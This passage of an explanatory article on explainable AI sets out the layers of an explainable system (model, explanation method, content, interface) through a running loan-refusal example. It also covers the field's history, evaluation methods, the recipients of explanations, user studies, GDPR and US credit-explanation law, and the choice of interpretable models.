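# The layers of explainable AI: interpretable models, post-hoc explanations, explanation content and interfaces, and who each is for

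## The four layers of an explainable system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its work concerns machine learning, in which a program learns from past examples how to turn an input into an output. The result is called a model. Some models fit on one page, but others consist of thousands or billions of numbers, and a person cannot tell by looking at them why the model produced a particular output.

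An explainable system can usefully be divided into four layers. The model produces the output. The explanation method, a separate algorithm, extracts an account of how the model behaves. The explanation content is the information selected from this account for a particular recipient, such as reasons, comparisons, examples or limits, before it is given any visual or spoken form. The explanation interface is the screen, text or dialogue through which the recipient reads and questions the explanation. The layers require different skills, so someone who can build a good credit model may not know how to write the letter that explains it.

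### One loan application

An invented example shows what passes from layer to layer. A lender's model scores applications on income, debts and missed payments. One applicant earns 42,000, owes 18,000 and has missed three payments. This applicant scores 30, which is 22 points below the 52 required for approval. A reference applicant earns 36,000, owes 6,000, has missed no payments and scores 60.

The model layer takes in three numbers and gives out one. Data scientists build it, usually with people who know lending. They pick a type of model, fit it to past loans and check how well it predicts the outcomes of loans they held back. Suppose the result is a model that adds together the outputs of several hundred decision trees. This model is opaque, meaning that people cannot directly follow how it works. A model can be opaque because of its size, its form or its owner's secrecy.

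A loan officer who asks why the score is 30 now needs an explanation method. The method takes in the model, the applicant's three numbers and often a point of comparison, here the reference applicant. It gives out a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The account may be an attribution: a number for each feature saying how much it contributed to the output. One common kind of attribution divides up the whole gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, so that the contributions satisfy

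income + debts + missed payments = 30 − 60 = −30.

The applicant earns 6,000 more than the reference applicant. If that raises the score, the first number is positive, and the other two must together subtract more than 30 points. Other methods produce a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change (here, for the score to reach 52). Others fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the opaque one. Machine-learning researchers devise these methods, including the well-known LIME and SHAP, and engineers often use them ready-made. Sokol and Vogt (2024) complain in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that builders put too little work into adapting them. LIME alone has three independent algorithmic parts, each with its own settings.

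Three signed numbers don't explain much to an applicant who doesn't know what a point is worth. The content layer determines what the applicant is told. It uses the method's output and whatever the lender knows about the recipient to select information, which has no layout yet. The applicant might be told that the score was 22 points short and that the missed payments and the debts both lowered it. An auditor might get the attributions for a thousand applications. Credit specialists and lawyers work on this layer, ideally with people who study how humans explain things to each other.

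In *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations are produced, Zhong (2026) allows this step only to select, order and word the findings that earlier steps recorded, not to add new ones. In the loan case, an attribution showing that debts pull the score down does not establish that repaying 5,000 would win approval. A letter promising that would need another run of the model to support it.

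Last, the interface layer presents the selection as a letter, a screen in the branch or a chat that takes follow-up questions. Interface designers build it, largely by testing designs with users. In one case study from *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), the design team of a news assistant drew up mock-ups that differed in the arrangement of data, the order of the user's tasks and the format of the explanation. The team watched people use the mock-ups and interviewed them afterwards.

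### What an interpretable model removes

The lender could replace the trees with a scorecard that adds a set number of points for each thousand of income and subtracts points for debt and for each missed payment. A loan officer can redo the sum by hand. The scorecard is an interpretable model, which means its form is simple enough that a suitably trained person can follow how it reaches its output without a separate explanation method.

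An interpretable model barely needs the second layer, post-hoc explanation, because the model's own form is the explanation. This also largely removes the concern about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually does. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, expect high correctness when an explanation comes directly from the model's parameters, as in linear regression, and lower correctness when it comes from a surrogate model. Sokol and Vogt conclude that interpretable models need only social validation, which means testing explanations with people in the setting where they will use them.

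Using an interpretable model doesn't reduce the work needed on the content and interface layers. An applicant who receives the complete scorecard has all the arithmetic but may still not see which line mattered or what to do about it. As Zhong puts it, an interpretable model still needs its relevant result communicated. Sokol and Vogt cite studies in which people found the formulation of linear models confusing, and in which drawings of decision trees misled them. A decision tree is a sequence of questions, and people took the question at the root of the drawing to be the most important feature. The drawing caused this error, even though the model was transparent and the explanation faithful.

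The asymmetry also has a limit on the interpretable side. A scorecard with four hundred lines has the same form as one with three, but nobody can hold it in mind. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability in Context* that linear models and decision trees become hard to understand once they have many features or a complex structure, so the border between interpretable and opaque models is often blurred. As the scorecard grows, the lender will at some point want a method to summarise it, and will then need the second layer again.

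### Where the separation comes from

The idea that an explanation has separable parts is older than modern machine learning. It grew out of expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned with rules based on specialists' knowledge. The best-documented example is MYCIN, built at Stanford to advise physicians on infectious diseases. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in a 1984 book on the project, describes how MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe, one of the developers, added a RULE command that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the group noticed that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, so they devised a way to translate it. The translation changed the interface, and therefore the audience, but not the underlying rule.

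Randy Davis then turned the RULE command into WHY. A physician could type WHY several times in a row to climb the chain of reasoning to its topmost goal, or type HOW to go down other branches. The group later collected bad answers and found that they had different causes. One was that some questions could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up earlier. In 1980, Jerry Wallis began building a prototype that addressed part of this problem. It rated rules and concepts for complexity and fitted the explanation to the user's expertise, which is a decision about content. Another cause was that MYCIN's rules did not include the mechanisms that made their conclusions follow from their premises, and rewording an explanation could not supply them.

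In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) judged that edited traces of a program's reasoning helped with debugging but had limited value for most users. In *Explaining control strategies in problem solving*, Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson (1989) listed presentation, user modelling, dialogue structure and the system's understanding of its own reasoning as separate parts of explanation, and held that the last provides the content. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), the better approaches arrived when the expert-system boom was effectively over, and few people adopted them.

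The split returned when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned to fund a programme on explainable AI. The briefing for bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), showed an "explainable model" and an "explanation interface" as separate boxes. DARPA required every development team to have both a machine-learning group and a human-computer interaction group. One further team would work on the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) concluded from the earlier era that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. The programme began in May 2017 with eleven development teams.

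Later authors divided the system more finely and for other purposes. Preece and colleagues proposed a single explanation object with three layers, meant to serve several audiences. Traceability ties the explanation to the model's internal states and shows that the system "did the thing right". Justification links input features to the output in meaningful terms, to show that the system did the right thing in this case. Assurance refers to policy and gives confidence that the system does the right thing in general. In their example, a wildlife monitor labels an image "gorilla". The first layer is a map of the pixels that mattered, the second identifies the gorilla features among them, and the third presents examples showing that the system does not label images of humans as gorillas.

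Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues arrived at four elements of explanation by sorting measurements. They started from the computer scientist Tim Miller's view that explanation involves a cognitive process that selects causes, a product, and a social process that transfers knowledge. They split the product in two because some measures depend on format (a score for machine-translated text is useless on a chart) and others do not. In the resulting scheme, generation selects the causes, abstraction is the selected causes without any format, format is how they are presented, and communication is the recipient's interaction with the result. Sokol and Vogt use three kinds of building block: technical ones (the predictive model and the algorithms that extract insights from it), social ones (the artefacts and interfaces that present those insights), and the communication protocols that connect the two.

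| Scheme | Model | Explanation method | Explanation content | Explanation interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Rule base | Record of the reasoning chain | The rule or chain that answers WHY or HOW | Typed commands, rules in English |
| DARPA (Gunning) | Explainable model | Explainable model | Explanation interface | Explanation interface |
| Preece and colleagues | Traceability points back to it | Supplies all three layers | Traceability, justification, assurance | No separate layer |
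| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Assessed along with generation | Generation | Abstraction | Format, communication |
| Sokol and Vogt | Technical | Technical | Social | Social, plus connecting protocols |

DARPA's diagram doesn't match the four layers exactly. Its "explainable model" box includes what Gunning and Aha call model induction, a set of techniques that experiment with any black-box model and infer an approximate, explainable one. Model induction is a post-hoc method, so the box combines two layers, interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. A reader of the diagram can't tell whether the explanation is the model itself or an approximation of it. This difference is especially important to a lender that has to defend a rejection.

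The schemes differ most on content. For Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, abstraction can be a plain table of features and their importance values, just as the algorithm returned them. In the loan case, somebody still has to decide which rows of that table the applicant should hear about. Sokol and Vogt count content as part of the artefact that people see. MYCIN's history supports treating content as a separate layer, since the group could translate a rule into fluent English and still answer the wrong question.

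Preece and colleagues instead define three layers by kind of claim, each with its main audience. Every layer needs a model, a method and some way of reaching the reader. Bello and colleagues also layer by audience, with an algorithmic and domain-based level, a human-centred level and a social level for non-experts. A lender can use such schemes to see whom an explanation serves, but they are less help in deciding which team should fix an explanation that turns out to be wrong. Zhong does divide by operation, but adds a separate role for interpreting the data, which the four layers leave out. This role matters because an attribution to "debts" means little until someone has settled whether a mortgage counts.

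### One decision or the whole model

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call an explanation local when it gives the reasons for a specific decision, as in their example of a rejected loan application. A local explanation might be "Three missed payments and debts of 18,000 brought this score down to 30." A global explanation describes general patterns, such as "Missed payments weigh more than income across all applications." Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people looking for bias or scientific understanding may need a global explanation, while someone who wants a justification for one decision needs a local one.

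Zhong notes that SHAP-style attributions for single cases can support a global analysis once an analyst gathers them over a whole dataset. Using a global pattern to explain a single case is riskier, because a pattern that holds on average may not have affected a particular applicant's score.

### Three levels of evaluation

When Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote their paper, researchers mostly judged explanations by a standard the two called "you'll know it when you see it". The paper sorted the alternatives into three levels, which later authors such as Sokol, Vogt and Zhong still use.

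Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a formal property as a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions, and computes it. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but the stand-in may not reflect quality. For example, a score for brevity doesn't show whether brief explanations help a loan officer. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the approach most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model in question, though they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

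In human-grounded evaluation, people do simplified tasks. The participants can be lay people, which makes studies cheaper and allows larger samples. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three designs. In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, even if the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what must change in the input to get a different one. In the loan case, a researcher could show volunteers the applicant's figures and the letter, and ask what would have raised the score to 52.

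Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks, such as loan officers deciding live applications, or the closest substitute the lender can arrange. It measures whether the explanations improve the work, for instance by helping officers catch more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped. This level is expensive, but it gives the most direct evidence. Its results can also contradict those from the cheaper levels. Sokol and Vogt report that studies with domain experts and real data can yield very different results from simplified ones.

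The three levels correspond to a simpler distinction between model-centred and human-centred measures. Researchers compute model-centred measures from the model and data without human participants, which is the functionally-grounded level. Human-centred measures test what people understand, decide or feel when they receive an explanation, and cover the other two levels. Tests of faithfulness are mostly model-centred. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues mapped measures from 29 papers onto their four elements and found that researchers measured user experience and interaction only at the last element, communication, where people receive the finished explanation.

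### When one layer's failure looks like another's

The main objection to this four-layer division is that the layers interact. Suppose the lender sends out its letters, and most rejected applicants still cannot say what would have got them approved. The letter may be badly written, or it may be clear but leave out the threshold of 52. The attribution may be wrong, or it may accurately describe a model that learned something senseless. A survey of applicants will not distinguish these causes. If the attribution is wrong but the team blames the wording, it can spend months polishing an account of reasons that the model never used.

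Success can also mislead, because an explanation can be plausible, meaning that it seems right to a person, without being faithful. Sokol and Vogt distinguish whether an explanation is correct from whether it is effective. A correct explanation is wasted if nobody understands it, while an incorrect one that convinces people is dangerous and would score well on an end-to-end test of users' trust or satisfaction. They also describe a correct explanation that its recipient rejects. Either the model relies on a spurious correlation and should be fixed, or the recipient misunderstands the subject and should be taught.

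They answer the objection by borrowing from software engineering. Programmers test each component alone (unit tests), then in groups (integration tests), then as part of the whole application (system tests), and finally check whether the application meets its users' needs (acceptance tests). For the loan, one unit test might run the attribution method on a scorecard whose true contributions the team already knows. Another might show people the letter with content the team knows is right. An integration test would check that the reasons in the letter match the attributions behind it, and a system test would run real files through the whole system. For the acceptance test, the team would ask applicants and loan officers whether they got what they needed. If the applicants did not, but the earlier tests passed, the team would have few possible causes left to check.

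The reply is good, but part of the objection still stands. Integration tests exist because parts that work separately can fail together, so testing each of the four layers separately is not enough. Sokol and Vogt also stretch the analogy when they say that a new algorithm for counterfactual explanations needs only algorithmic checks because other researchers have already tested that type of explanation thoroughly with people. But they stress in the same paper that results from user studies do not necessarily transfer from one setting to another. By that reasoning, a lender should still test its counterfactual letters on its own applicants.

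Other work offers tools for the same problem. DARPA's evaluation plan, as Gunning and Aha describe it, compared people who used a system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and added a conventional system as a control. Deliberately leaving out parts of an explanation can show which parts produce the effect, even in an end-to-end test. Zhong proposes that every claim that reaches the recipient keep a link to the operation and evidence that produced it, so that a wrong sentence in a letter can be traced to its source. Such a record helps locate a fault once someone has noticed it, but Zhong is clear that even a complete record does not establish that the explanation is faithful or that anyone understood it.

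The testing analogy is weakest for explanations given in conversation. Sokol and Vogt found many ways to evaluate the artefacts people see, but hardly any to evaluate the process of explaining over several turns. A lender can run all four kinds of test on a letter. If it gives applicants a chat window instead, each applicant will ask different questions in a different order, and there is no settled way yet to judge whether the whole exchange explained anything.

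## Finding out who needs an explanation and what they can read

A lender that chooses an explanation method before identifying who needs the explanation is likely to end up explaining the model to its own engineers. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that many methods don't specify a user, so the people who understand them best are those who build them. They cite research on organisations that said they wanted to give users insight into their models, but only the developers used the explanations.

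Explaining a model starts with a list of who will receive an explanation, what each recipient wants to do with it and what each already knows. This list can rule out some methods. For example, an applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying needs a counterfactual explanation, which an attribution tool doesn't compute.

### Roles, communities and kinds of knowledge

The quickest way to draw up the list is by role. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six, and apply them to a loan application among other cases:

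- Creators own or build the system. Here they are the lender and its data scientists, or an outside firm.
- Operators enter the data and receive the output, as the lender's customer-facing staff do.
- Executors make the decision that the output informs. Tomsett and colleagues put senior employees here, because they set the rule and the staff at the counter only pass on the result.
- Decision-subjects are the affected persons, in this case the applicant.
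- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training, mostly earlier applicants.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system, for example as financial regulators or ombudsmen.

One person can hold several roles, and it isn't always clear who holds which. In a medical example, the researchers debated whether the executor was the doctor, who acts on the system's advice, or the patient, who finally accepts or refuses the treatment.

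Going through the roles reveals recipients a lender would otherwise forget and shows where their interests conflict. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. An examiner who investigates a refusal a year later should see the same explanation the lender had at the time, and the model should answer the examiner's what-if questions as it would have then. A lender that retrains its model every month therefore has to keep the old versions.

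Preece and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, sort people by motive instead. Developers want to build applications that work. Theorists want to understand the models themselves, particularly neural networks. Ethicists, who in this scheme include lawyers, journalists and politicians, want fairness and accountability. Users need to decide whether to act on an output, or to justify having done so.

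Software engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a team built the system right, from validation, which is checking whether it built the right system. In the loan example, a developer who discovers that the model reads some debts in the wrong currency is verifying, while a critic who asks whether a payment missed ten years ago should count at all is validating. Of the four communities, Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists lean towards verification, and so towards methods that expose a model's inner workings, while users and ethicists care more about what the system does and get more from post-hoc explanations. They admit that this risks overgeneralising, and a financial regulator who wants to inspect the model's internals is an exception. Their user community is also very broad. In an insurance example, it includes the employee who runs the tool,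 the director of the company and the clients.

Suresh and colleagues object to grouping people by role because a role combines what people know with what they need. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer without having the developer's training. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a diagnosis but need quite different explanations. Sorting people from novice to expert doesn't solve this, since it treats expertise as a single scale.

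"Beyond Expertise and Roles" replaces roles with a grid that describes people by their kinds of knowledge and the contexts in which they have it. Formal knowledge is textbook theory. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply that theory with tools, learned through practice. Personal knowledge comes from experience and from the values of a person's communities. The three contexts are machine learning, the data domain (here, lending) and the milieu, meaning the wider physical and social setting.

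A loan officer may have plenty of instrumental knowledge of lending, such as how to read a credit file, but no formal knowledge of machine learning. The applicant has personal knowledge of the data. If one of the three missed payments on record was a bank's mistake, the applicant may be the only person who knows it. Personal knowledge of machine learning, such as a researcher's intuition, came up in only two of the 58 papers that Suresh and colleagues coded, while 23 described people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning and 15 described people with formal knowledge of it.

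They describe needs separately, on three levels. The top level consists of two long-term goals, understanding and trust. The middle level has seven objectives, including improving the model, complying with regulations, justifying an action and contesting a decision. The lowest level consists of concrete tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination helps an applicant to contest a refusal and a compliance officer to approve a model. People in different roles can also share an objective, since lawyers and activists may contest decisions made about other people.

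Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete unless it covers the social setting, such as how redlining, the US practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, shaped the data. An auditor looking for bias needs that history, but a lender probably couldn't include it in a refusal letter and still give the applicant a usable reason.

The two approaches work well together. A lender can go through the six roles to check that nobody is missing, which takes an afternoon, and then use the grid to find out what the people in each role know. The second step takes longer because the lender has to ask them.

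### The recipients of one loan decision

For the applicant who scored 30 against a threshold of 52, the result might look like this.

| Recipient | Question | Layer mainly used | Expertise needed | Action the explanation should allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model work as we intended, and where does it fail? | Model, explanation method | Machine learning, including the limits of the explanation method | Correct the data or retrain the model |
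| Validator or auditor | Are the patterns defensible, and do the explanations match the model? | Explanation method | Statistics, credit risk, enough machine learning to challenge the developer | Approve the model, restrict it or send it back |
| Loan officer | Can I rely on this 30? | Explanation content, interface | Reading credit files, knowing what the score leaves out | Follow the score, override it or request documents |
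| Applicant | Why did you refuse me, is my record right, and what would change the result? | Explanation content, interface | Knowledge of their own finances | Correct an error, contest the refusal or reapply |
| Regulator | Did the lender obey the law, in this case and in general? | Explanation content, with access to the layers below | Law, with technical help | Order a correction, impose a penalty or close the case |

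The last column is the most useful for judging a draft explanation. "Your debts and missed payments lowered your score" lets the applicant check the record for errors. It doesn't help much with reapplying, because nobody can undo a missed payment and the sentence gives no figure for the debts.

Suresh and colleagues note that people's needs change as they grow familiar with a model. A loan officer may want a reason for every score in the first week but, after a thousand applications, only a warning about unusual ones.

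### Whether expertise protects

People with technical training need care too, so the lender cannot simply give its developers the standard charts and spend its effort on customers. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well such charts serve data scientists, and the results were poor.

They first watched eleven people at a large technology company use one of two tools to examine US census data from 1994 and a model that predicted who earned more than 50,000 dollars. Six participants had a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five had SHAP, which produces attributions, applied to an opaque model made of decision trees. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, which made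 predicted income spike at that age. Four of the eleven noticed the problem. One of the others looked at the spike and concluded: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 data scientists followed. About half saw charts whose feature names had been rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but rated it no less ready for deployment than the others did. About two-thirds of the whole sample rated it ready to some degree. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant in charts that explained single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for the global charts. GAM users answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than SHAP users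 and with less mental effort. The interpretable model was therefore easier to read, but users still needed its charts explained.

Within this group, respondents who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues hadn't planned these analyses, and the links between experience and confidence are weak (correlations of −0.17 and −0.27). But some experienced respondents made a mistake that novices could not. They relied on their intuition about good performance figures and only glanced at the explanation.

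In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) compared people with and without a technical background. They recruited 96 students on a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain language, and another only announced each move ("I will stand still"). The third displayed the numbers the program used to choose its actions, but without labels, so participants could not tell which number belonged to which action.

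Participants then ranked the robots. The AI students gave first place on all five scales, including confidence and understandability, to the robot that gave reasons. They also ranked the robot with the unlabelled numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they could get no usable reason from the numbers. The online workers ranked the number robot below the announcing robot on every scale except intelligence, where they had no clear preference among the three.

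Both groups gave the numbers too much credit, for different reasons. Some students felt that they could do more with numbers if something went wrong. The others could be impressed by numbers because they did not understand them. Lahaye (2024) reproduces one such comment about the number robot (NR) in the lecture slides *Explainable AI*: "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". The study measured impressions of an imaginary rescue rather than understanding of a real model, and students partway through a degree may not respond as practising engineers would. Even so, a lender has reason to worry about a screen that shows a loan officer "30" to six decimal places.

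In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave ten novices and ten experts three kinds of explanation inside DashAI, a program for building models without programming. At least 80% of participants completed each task, with the lowest rate for a SHAP-style explanation of a single case. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher than experts did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Experts complained that the explanations were incomplete and lacked detail. The novices' ratings are hard to interpret, since novices may have been satisfied because they couldn't tell what was missing.

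Other evidence suggests that expertise helps people use explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which 36 people used software that builds models automatically, and only the machine-learning experts came to understand the learning process better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, classify cases less accurately. Those experiments measured how well people and the AI performed together, so people may have done worse because they misjudged when to rely on the AI, rather than because they misunderstood the model.

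According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), domain experts rely less on explanations of single cases, because they can often judge a case from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. An experienced loan officer who sees 18,000 of debt and three missed payments hardly needs a chart to explain the low score, but if the model ignores savings, the officer might learn something from being told so.

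Together, these studies suggest that technical experience makes people somewhat better at reading explanations and more demanding of them, but that they still make many errors, including some that their experience causes. The studies don't show how large the advantage is, because Kaur and colleagues had no lay group, and the studies by Ehsan and colleagues and by Abarca and colleagues compared groups mainly on their opinions of the explanations. A lender that wants to know whether its own developers and officers can read a chart will have to test them with questions whose answers it already knows.

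### The people in between

Most applicants never meet the people who built the model, so explanations reach them through intermediaries who have to understand the builders and talk to the applicants. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) distinguish model builders, model breakers and model consumers in industry. The breakers include domain experts, product managers and auditors, who test a model's behaviour against what they know of its subject. Hong and colleagues conclude that people in these roles negotiate interpretability with one another while they plan, build and deploy a model. What counts as an adequate explanation therefore depends partly on who took part in those negotiations.

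Translation is necessary because people in different roles can interpret the same figure differently. Ehsan and colleagues recall an ethnographic study in which business analysts used a model's accuracy score to judge whether it performed well or badly, while the data scientists who worked with them also considered the types of error behind the score. In lending, these would be refusing loans to people who would have repaid and granting loans to people who would not. The two errors harm different people in different ways, which readers may miss if they see only the accuracy score and don't know to ask about the errors.

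Loan officers are intermediaries too. In Tomsett and colleagues' scheme, an operator may pass on everything the system provides or only a summary, and may have to consult the system again to answer further questions. An officer with only a printed list of reasons can't consult it again.

Intermediaries also pass on their own misreadings. Kaur and colleagues asked their respondents how they would persuade a customer to accept or reject the model. Some of those who favoured deployment built a plausible story around the charts, including the manipulated ones, and some would have asked the customer to trust their judgement. The customer would have had no way to notice the mistake. The lender should therefore give its intermediaries the reasons in an explanation and also tell them what the score leaves out and which conclusions the attributions don't support.

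Language models could take over some of this translation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how model-written text about explanation charts affects people's sense of understanding and their trust. Its background review notes that earlier studies focused on domain experts, leaving open whether people without that expertise benefit.

### What the law owes to whom

For some rows of the table, the law requires the lender to give an explanation. European and US rules differ in whom they protect and what the lender must say.

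The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose data companies process. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may still make such decisions, for instance where a contract requires them, but must then let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The "right to an explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, and scholars have argued for years about whether it is legally binding. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The explanation dialogues* that a right to contest a decision would be meaningless if people could not understand the decision.

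Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would satisfy this duty, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against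 the person's.

This access right applies only to automated decisions. The same court had ruled in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. However, if an officer really weighs the case, the applicant may not have this right.

The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. A lender that buys its model can demand this from the vendor, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in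 a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision was based on the system's output and affects them significantly and, in their view, adversely. This right applies even if an officer made the final choice, but only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere.

The Act's original 2024 text makes both articles applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring. The proposal did not list Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were among those to be postponed. A lender should therefore take its dates from the consolidated text in force rather than the 2024 original.

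US law is older and narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. Regulation B rules out the statement that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "you were 22 points short" would not be enough. "Missed payments" and "level of debt" might be, if they were the real reasons. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

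For scoring systems, the commentary also allows reasons to be chosen by picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of a comparison group. That group can be all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The choice of group can change which reasons come first, just as the choice of reference applicant changes an attribution.

The same refusal therefore needs a different explanation in the United States than in Europe. American law requires that applicants be told the main reasons, but not what would have produced a different result. The European court has said that the latter could suffice. Neither body of law requires a particular explanation method, but an attribution chart alone seems a weak way to meet the requirements of either.

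### How legal experts received the charts

State and colleagues asked experts on the GDPR and automated decisions what they thought of existing explanation methods. They contacted around thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of internal legal consultant at a bank that used an opaque model to refuse credit and sent its customers a post-hoc explanation.

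Each expert saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks the features by their influence across all customers, and two of three explanations of a single refusal. The three were a local SHAP chart, a table from a method called DiCE that showed similar customers with a different outcome, and a pair of if-then rules from a method called LORE. Each came with a short text. Every expert judged one correct refusal and one mistaken one, and the answers did not differ noticeably between the two.

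The global chart did worst. The experts found that it gave customers no information about their own case, and one thought it misleading. They rated the local SHAP chart anywhere from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". They were evenly split on whether it would help someone contest a refusal, and largely agreed that it would not let anyone verify that the decision was lawful and fair. DiCE did slightly better, since a small majority thought it suitable for contesting a decision. Others objected that a list of changes is advice on getting a different answer next time, and is little help in judging whether this answer was justified. Only four people saw LORE, and they were completely divided on it.

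In the interviews, several experts asked for plain text next to the charts, and for global and local information together. Two wanted a justification for why the bank was entitled to weigh these factors as it did, which none of the methods can supply. An attribution may show that missed payments lowered the score, but the justification for counting them has to come from the lender's policy and the law.

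Participants disagreed about whether customers need to understand an explanation to contest a decision. One questionnaire respondent wrote that "they can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". In an interview, an expert ranked an efficient complaints procedure above intelligible rules. If they are right, a lender would do more good by shifting some of its effort from improving charts to handling complaints.

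State and colleagues don't claim to show what lawyers in general think, and nine questionnaires would be too few to do so. No bank customers took part, so the experts were guessing when they judged what an average customer would understand. The experts' own difficulties are firmer evidence. One interviewee said the charts had been unclear "even [to] me, who has read a paper or two".

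## Choosing and building an interpretable model

The legal experts State and colleagues consulted were judging post-hoc explanations of an opaque model. A bank could avoid some of their difficulties by using an interpretable model. Its predictions may be less accurate, and the bank can find out only by building both kinds of model and comparing them.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, using additive models as a step towards more complex ones, and measuring how well each predicts. In the loan case, the lender would fit a scorecard and the several hundred trees to the same past loans, then test both on the most recent loans, which it held back, because it will use the model on future applicants. Both models need the same features and equally careful tuning. Even a fair comparison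 covers only loans the lender granted, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

If the trees are more accurate, the lender has to decide whether the extra correct decisions are worth losing the ability to inspect the model directly. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) advise data scientists to prefer interpretable models whenever performance requirements allow. They imagine a diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases and explains nothing, and a physician who errs in 15% but can explain every decision. Most people, they suggest, would hesitate to trust the tool. But choosing the physician means 13 more errors in every hundred cases, and many patients would not accept that in exchange for an explanation, though few would object if the gap were a tenth of a percentage point.

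### Three senses of transparency

A lender that asks for an interpretable model should say what it wants to do with the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent.

The strictest form of interpretability is simulatability, which means that a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every step to the output in a reasonable time, as a loan officer can with a three-line scorecard. Lipton notes that following one prediction may be much easier than grasping the whole model. For example, a balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves takes only ten questions per applicant, but nobody can keep all its branches in mind.

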